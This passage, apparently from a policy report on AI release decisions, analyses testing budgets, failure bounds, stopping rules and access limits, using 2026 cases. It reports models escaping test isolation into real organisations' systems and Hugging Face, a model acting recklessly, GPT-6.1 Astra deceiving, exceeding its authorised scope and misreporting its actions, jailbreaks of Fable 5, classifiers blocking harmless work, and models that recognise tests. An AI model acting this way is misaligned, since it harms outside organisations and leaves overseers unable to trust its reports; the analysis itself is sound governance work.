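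Everyone else gets Fable 5.1, which on most interfaces falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 for flagged hacking requests, as Fable 5 did. Its classifiers consistently flagged requests in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and the company concludes that Fable 5.1 adds no hacking ability beyond that of Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds for users who trigger the classifiers, but an attacker who gets past them has access to the same model as the vetted users.

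The testing behind this release was modest. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and no complete exploit using Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allows the requests involved. If the 74 hours count as two campaigns, the upper bound on the next campaign's chance of success is 78%. Anthropic also had other tests, and it calls jailbreaking Fable 5.1 "extremely difficult, though not impossible". No plausible number of extra hours would have brought the bound near 1 in 10 million, whereas deciding who could use the unrestricted version changed the risk directly.

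The company offering the public agent could do the same. The figures below are invented, and the regulator still accepts $1 million a year.

| Version of the agent | Serious attempts a year | Harm from one success | Largest tolerable p | Clean campaigns needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $120 billion |
| Vetted users only | 5 | $10 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | $600 million |
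| Vetted users, no access to outside computers | 5 | $100 million | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | $6 million |

Testing can adequately assess only the last version. The result depends on the limits holding and on the vetting, because a criminal who passes it may be more capable than the 995 it kept out. The restrictions also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless work, and a small security team may not have the time or credentials to apply for more access.

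### Withholding the system

Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest choices when nobody can show that a system meets its requirement: deploy it with limited confidence, keep it out of use, or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They considered the last a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating their evidence.

The argument for withholding a release is strongest when the release cannot be undone. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $50 million of benefits a year for ten years, with a 2% chance of a hidden danger that does $10 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $300 million on average. If the company could learn whether the danger was real by keeping the weights private for a year, and then published only if it found no danger, the average would rise to about $440 million, despite the lost year of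 benefits. If the year gave it only an even chance of spotting the danger, waiting would still be worth about $345 million. The people who would suffer from a catastrophe are also mostly not the ones who profit from the release, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

Companies do sometimes delay training or release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). A withheld model can still cause harm, particularly if staff keep using it internally or somebody steals the weights.

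Withholding a system can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. Human drivers were involved in crashes that killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. If self-driving cars were even 10% safer, a country that waited two centuries for proof would lose thousands of lives a year. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini argue that people fail often enough at surgery that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the danger. If the hospital's adviser prevents $2 million of harm a year and causes $1 million, each year of further testing leaves patients with a net $1 million of harm that the adviser would have prevented. Security teams that cannot use the best model also find fewer flaws in their own systems, while attackers may have a rival's model.

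A company that holds back alone may lose ground to less careful ones. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that shared rules would let each company slow down knowing what its rivals had to do. The reasoning is sound where rivals are close behind, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making the argument. It is a much better argument for common rules than for releasing a dangerous model, because a second unguarded copy of a capability still gives attackers another way in.

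The harm from waiting is the strongest reason to release when the alternative is already killing people and each failure does limited damage, as with cars and medication. That reason is weaker when one failure could outweigh decades of benefits. Even then, the developer can usually make a limited release by keeping the weights private, giving the model to people who defend hospitals and power grids, and leaving out the tools that would make a mistake irreversible.

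## Setting the bar for release

Even a limited release leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Engineers call a risk tolerable if people put up with it for a benefit and someone keeps it under control. The regulator in the earlier example accepted $1 million of expected harm a year from the public agent. Testing could not have produced that figure, because it depends on how people value the agent's benefits and on who would suffer from its failures.

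### Who may accept a risk

The shop can accept an occasional wrong refund because it pays for the mistake. The hospital's patients and the public agent's possible victims bear risks they did not choose. A public authority has a better claim than the developer to accept those risks on their behalf, although it usually depends on the developer for information about the model.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that such an authority formally and publicly set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an operating domain, ε, before anyone tests the system. The operating domain covers the variations in wording, format or sensor noise that the system must handle. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass only if the bound were no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society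 will accept in return for getting around.

Fixing δ first stops a developer from choosing a target that its model has already met. It also lets an outsider repeat the test and overturn the certificate. The authority can divide δ between conditions, weighting each by how often it occurs:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure in condition i) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is the share of use in condition i. The weighting can hide an unfair result. Suppose the hospital's limit is one failure in 250,000 queries, and 90% of its queries concern adults, 9.9% children and 0.1% newborns. An adviser that failed once in 500,000 queries about adults, once in 100,000 about children and once in 1,000 about newborns would pass, because its weighted total is 3.8 failures per million queries and the limit is 4. To prevent this, the authority would need a separate limit for newborns.

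The proposed measuring tools are much less developed than the idea. They make small random changes to an input, record how confident the model is in its best wrong answer, and fit a bell curve to the results to estimate how often the model would answer wrongly. For language models with random typing errors, the results often do not fit the curve, in which case the guarantee does not apply. In one such experiment the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion target Levy and Perl use in their example of a car's automatic braking system. Their formula requires about 2 quintillion samples to bring the margin of error down to one in a billion with 99% confidence.

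Levy and Perl's proposal also excludes deliberate attacks, since it follows aviation in treating failures as random events. This kind of certificate could suit the hospital, whose nurses are not trying to break the adviser. For the public agent, the authority would have to set a different bar, such as how much skill and time an attack must require.

### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

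A developer that meets a fixed δ has no reason to do better. British safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the courts have held that they may stop only when the cost of a further precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If an extra check on the adviser cost $30,000 a year and prevented $20,000 of expected harm, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but British law might still require it.

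The duty comes with upper and lower limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and it regards a chance below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator has to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

Suppose the hospital's adviser gives a harmful dose once in 250,000 queries, one harmful dose in ten is fatal, and each patient is the subject of five queries a year. A patient's chance of dying from the adviser's mistakes is then 1 in 500,000 a year. That is well below the outer limit but above the level at which the hospital could stop looking for improvements.

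The weakness of this approach, which Levy and Perl's does not share, is that "reasonably practicable" has no fixed value. A developer and a regulator can disagree about it in good faith, and the developer usually knows more about the costs. The two approaches work well together. The authority would set a limit that no release may exceed, and the developer would have to justify stopping anywhere below it.

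### When another week of testing is worth its cost

A developer also needs to know when to stop testing. Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a decision, which gives a simple rule. Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as

q × d × L > C

where q is the chance that the system still has a serious flaw, d is the chance that a week of testing would find it, L is the loss if the flaw reached users, and C is the cost of the week, including the benefits that users miss while they wait. The rule assumes that the developer can repair whatever the testers find. After each clean week, q falls to

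q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The example below uses invented figures, with a 20% chance of a serious flaw at the start and a 30% chance of finding it in any week.

| | Shop assistant | Medication adviser | Public agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a serious flaw (L) | $20,000 | $500,000 | $10 billion |
| Cost of a week (C) | $5,000 | $15,000 | $5 million |
| Expected loss avoided by the first week | $1,200 | $30,000 | $600 million |
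| Clean weeks before the developer should stop | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Expected loss that remains | $4,000 | $39,000 | $12 million |

The hospital's first three weeks of testing avoid expected losses of about $30,000, $22,000 and $16,000. A fourth week would avoid $12,000, less than it costs. A duty like the British one might require the hospital to keep testing until the cost was three times the benefit, in which case it would stop after six clean weeks.

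A four-week quota for everyone would make the shop spend $20,000 to avoid about $3,000 of expected loss, and it would let the public agent's developer stop 11 weeks too soon. A quota also doesn't change with what the testers find. If the hospital's testers found a serious flaw in the fourth week that raised the estimated chance of another one to 30%, a fifth week would be worth $45,000, more than any week before it, but the quota would still end testing after the fourth.

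Quotas have the advantage that an outsider can check them. Under the other rule, a developer could shorten its testing by choosing a low value for q or L. Even an honest developer would test less if it counted only its own losses. If the agent's developer expected to pay $100 million of the $10 billion, the first week of testing would be worth $6 million to it and the second only $4.5 million, so it would stop after one week instead of 15. A regulator would therefore have to require that L include harm to everyone.

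The rule can also end testing too early when testers need several weeks to build their tools, because they find little in the first week. The developer should compare the value of the whole block of weeks with its cost.

The developer needs a separate limit for release, such as the loss-ratio threshold or a ceiling on expected harm, because a system can be too dangerous to release even when it is time to stop testing. In the example, the public agent still carries $12 million of expected loss after 15 clean weeks, 12 times what the regulator would accept in a year. The expected loss is larger if the testers cannot find some kinds of flaw. If half the original 20% came from such flaws, the testers would stop after 12 clean weeks, with about $1.1 billion of expected loss remaining. If a model could recognise every test and behave well in it, d would be close to zero, and under the rule the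 developer would be right not to test, even though the system might be very dangerous.

### Harm caused by testing

Testing can itself do damage, and the events of 2026 showed that developers should account for this when deciding how much to test. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

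Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, six ended with a model inside a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious incident, four runs of the same test got into one company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model put malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not reached the third when it published its account.

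Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This is a crude estimate, since it comes from tests with a known fault in their isolation, but it shows how to extend the stopping rule:

q × d × L > C + (runs per week × chance of escape per run × harm per escape)

If a week of testing the public agent took 10,000 runs and each escape did $1 million of harm, the last term would be about $430,000, and the developer should stop after 14 clean weeks instead of 15. At $100 million per escape, it should stop after eight. Repairing the isolation would almost certainly be cheaper than giving up seven weeks of useful testing.

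Tests of hacking ability are especially prone to this problem because testers often switch off the safeguards that protect the public. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three original incidents. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, but the earliest of the three incidents had happened in April, and in August Anthropic found a fourth from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

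Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. The accidents revealed misalignment more serious than any that Anthropic's checks before release had found, but they harmed three outside organisations.

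In November, OpenAI published stricter rules for its tests and training. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models offline, halts work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A stop that fast would limit the damage from a run lasting many hours, if someone or something notices the problem.

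### What current rules require

None of the main frameworks gives a developer a number like δ. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks each company to set its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk and to add a safety margin. Under both documents, the developer must justify a release but decides for itself what justification is good enough.

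A company may also use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match California's frontier AI law and the EU code. It notes that OpenAI's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A model could in principle meet one definition and not the other.

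Rules about time mostly concern when to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation timetables among the features that developers' policies share, along with conditions for halting development and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. A timetable can require testing before release and again afterwards without specifying how many hours to spend.

The EU code goes furthest on independence. It calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company decides whether a release needs outside testing. Neither is as demanding as the higher audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

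A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is the maximum, so evaluators may have less time to test. Anthropic later promised government evaluators expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and it sets no minimum period.

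The burden of proof can matter as much as any of these details. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its upcoming model. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under this approach, uncertainty is enough to trigger precautions. A developer that took precautions only after finding proof of critical ability would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

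### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order. The company had tested the model's safeguards thoroughly by its own standard. The bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

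Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

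The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the demonstration code could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the method had reached only into the safety margin and had not unlocked any ability unique to Fable 5.

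More than 300 people in the security industry also doubted that the finding justified the shutdown. They signed an open letter arguing that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason. The letter shows professional opinion but does not report a separate test of the jailbreak. Much of the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the strongest interest in the finding being minor. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

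The government's caution is easier to defend for the first few days than for the whole period. On 12 June, nobody knew whether a method that worked for one task would also work for more dangerous ones, and checking took time. By 26 June, when it let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, the government had already had two weeks to compare Fable 5 with weaker models. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

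The returning model had a new, stricter classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often, even though, according to Anthropic, users could already use older models to do what it was meant to prevent.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer could not have worked out from the voluntary arrangement which finding would lead to a withdrawal.

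### Defining a failure

The dispute was largely about what counted as a failure. The same evidence gives different results under different definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Result for Fable 5 by 30 June |
|---|---|
| Any way past the classifiers | Failed within three days of release |
| Hacking help that weaker public models cannot give | Passed, according to Anthropic's tests |
| A universal jailbreak | None found |

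A clean test result is meaningless until someone has chosen which row of the table sets the bar for release. The first row is too strict to be useful, since Anthropic says that probably no model can resist every jailbreak. The third is too loose on its own because it would not count a narrow method, even one that disabled a power grid.

Anthropic is working with partners to try to define how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak separately for its gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of use and availability, then add the four scores to find the level.

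The Amazon finding would apparently have been CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic gives Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021, as one example. A jailbroken model that discovered it then would have scored highly, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner now detects it.

Adding up scores can understate a rare but terrible result. A jailbreak that works against a single vulnerability gets no points for breadth, even if that vulnerability is in software that half the world uses. The draft therefore lets assessors raise the final level but never lower it. They might raise it when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, when the developer has no quick fix, or when the jailbreak is more harmful when combined with another.

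The comparison with existing tools also has a weakness, because the baseline changes as those tools do. If one company has poor safeguards, a jailbreak of another company's model gets a lower score. The scale covers only hacking, so a developer would need other definitions for biological misuse, accidents and a model's own harmful actions.

Even so, a scale like this allows a usable release rule. The developer of the public agent could promise to release it only if testers with stated skills and access had found nothing above CJS-1 in their last 1,000 hours. It could also state in advance that it would restrict access if a CJS-3 finding came after release. Outsiders could then argue about the score while having some agreement on what each score meant. An outside body should do the scoring, or at least check it, because the developer will always have a reason to prefer the lower level.

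### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately.

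In this case the developer found the problem before release and made the decision itself, and no customers lost a tool they were already using. The failure also differed in type. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by adding another classifier, because the concern was what users could get from Fable 5. A model that misreports its own actions is harder to repair from outside, since the people and programs monitoring it rely partly on what it reports.

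The previous model is a convenient bar because the developer can compare a new model with it without estimating an absolute failure rate. But a new model with the same failure rate can still do more harm if it has more users or if its abilities make each failure worse.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for it, because the company might decide differently when a rival is ahead or money is short. The Fable 5 episode suggests that giving the decision to a government is not enough, because officials without an agreed definition of failure can also act unpredictably. OpenAI itself wants public institutions to be better able to evaluate models before release.

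### Mandatory waiting periods

A government could require every developer to wait a fixed time after finishing a model before releasing it. The case for this is strongest when the developer would bear little of the harm. In the earlier example, the public agent's developer would stop testing after one clean week if it counted only its own losses. A required four-week wait would add three weeks, which would cost $15 million and avoid about $980 million of expected loss to everyone.

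A wait, like other shared rules, would reduce the penalty for being careful. It would also give outsiders time to examine the model. The government acted on Amazon's report three days after Fable 5's launch. If the researchers had studied the model during a month's wait, Anthropic and the government could have argued about the result before anyone depended on the product. Security teams could use the same month to repair their systems with the model's help.

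The main objection is that a delay doesn't reveal problems unless someone uses the time to look for them. If nobody tested the public agent during the three extra weeks, they would still cost $15 million and avoid no loss. Anthropic's April incidents went unnoticed for about three months because nobody had examined the records in the right way, and a 30-day delay without that examination would not have revealed them. The company may also be using the model internally throughout the wait, with fewer safeguards than the public version would have.

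A fixed waiting period, like a fixed quota of hours, would needlessly delay the shop's assistant and might be far too short for the agent. Applying the rule to every update could delay an urgent security fix, but exempting updates would tempt developers to call a new model an update. Companies in other countries and people who publish a model's weights might not have to wait at all.

A developer can also pause until it has met certain conditions, rather than until a set date. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one of them under those requirements on 28 August. A condition is better than a date when everyone can tell whether the developer has met it. But OpenAI wrote the conditions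 for its own restart, and a company under commercial pressure might decide too early that it has met them.

A short mandatory minimum testing period for high-stakes models would avoid the worst of both problems, provided that outside testers had full access throughout and the developer had to address their findings before release. Low-stakes products and urgent repairs could be exempt. In the meantime, the developer could give vetted customers limited use of the model if it could stop and reverse any harm the model might cause.
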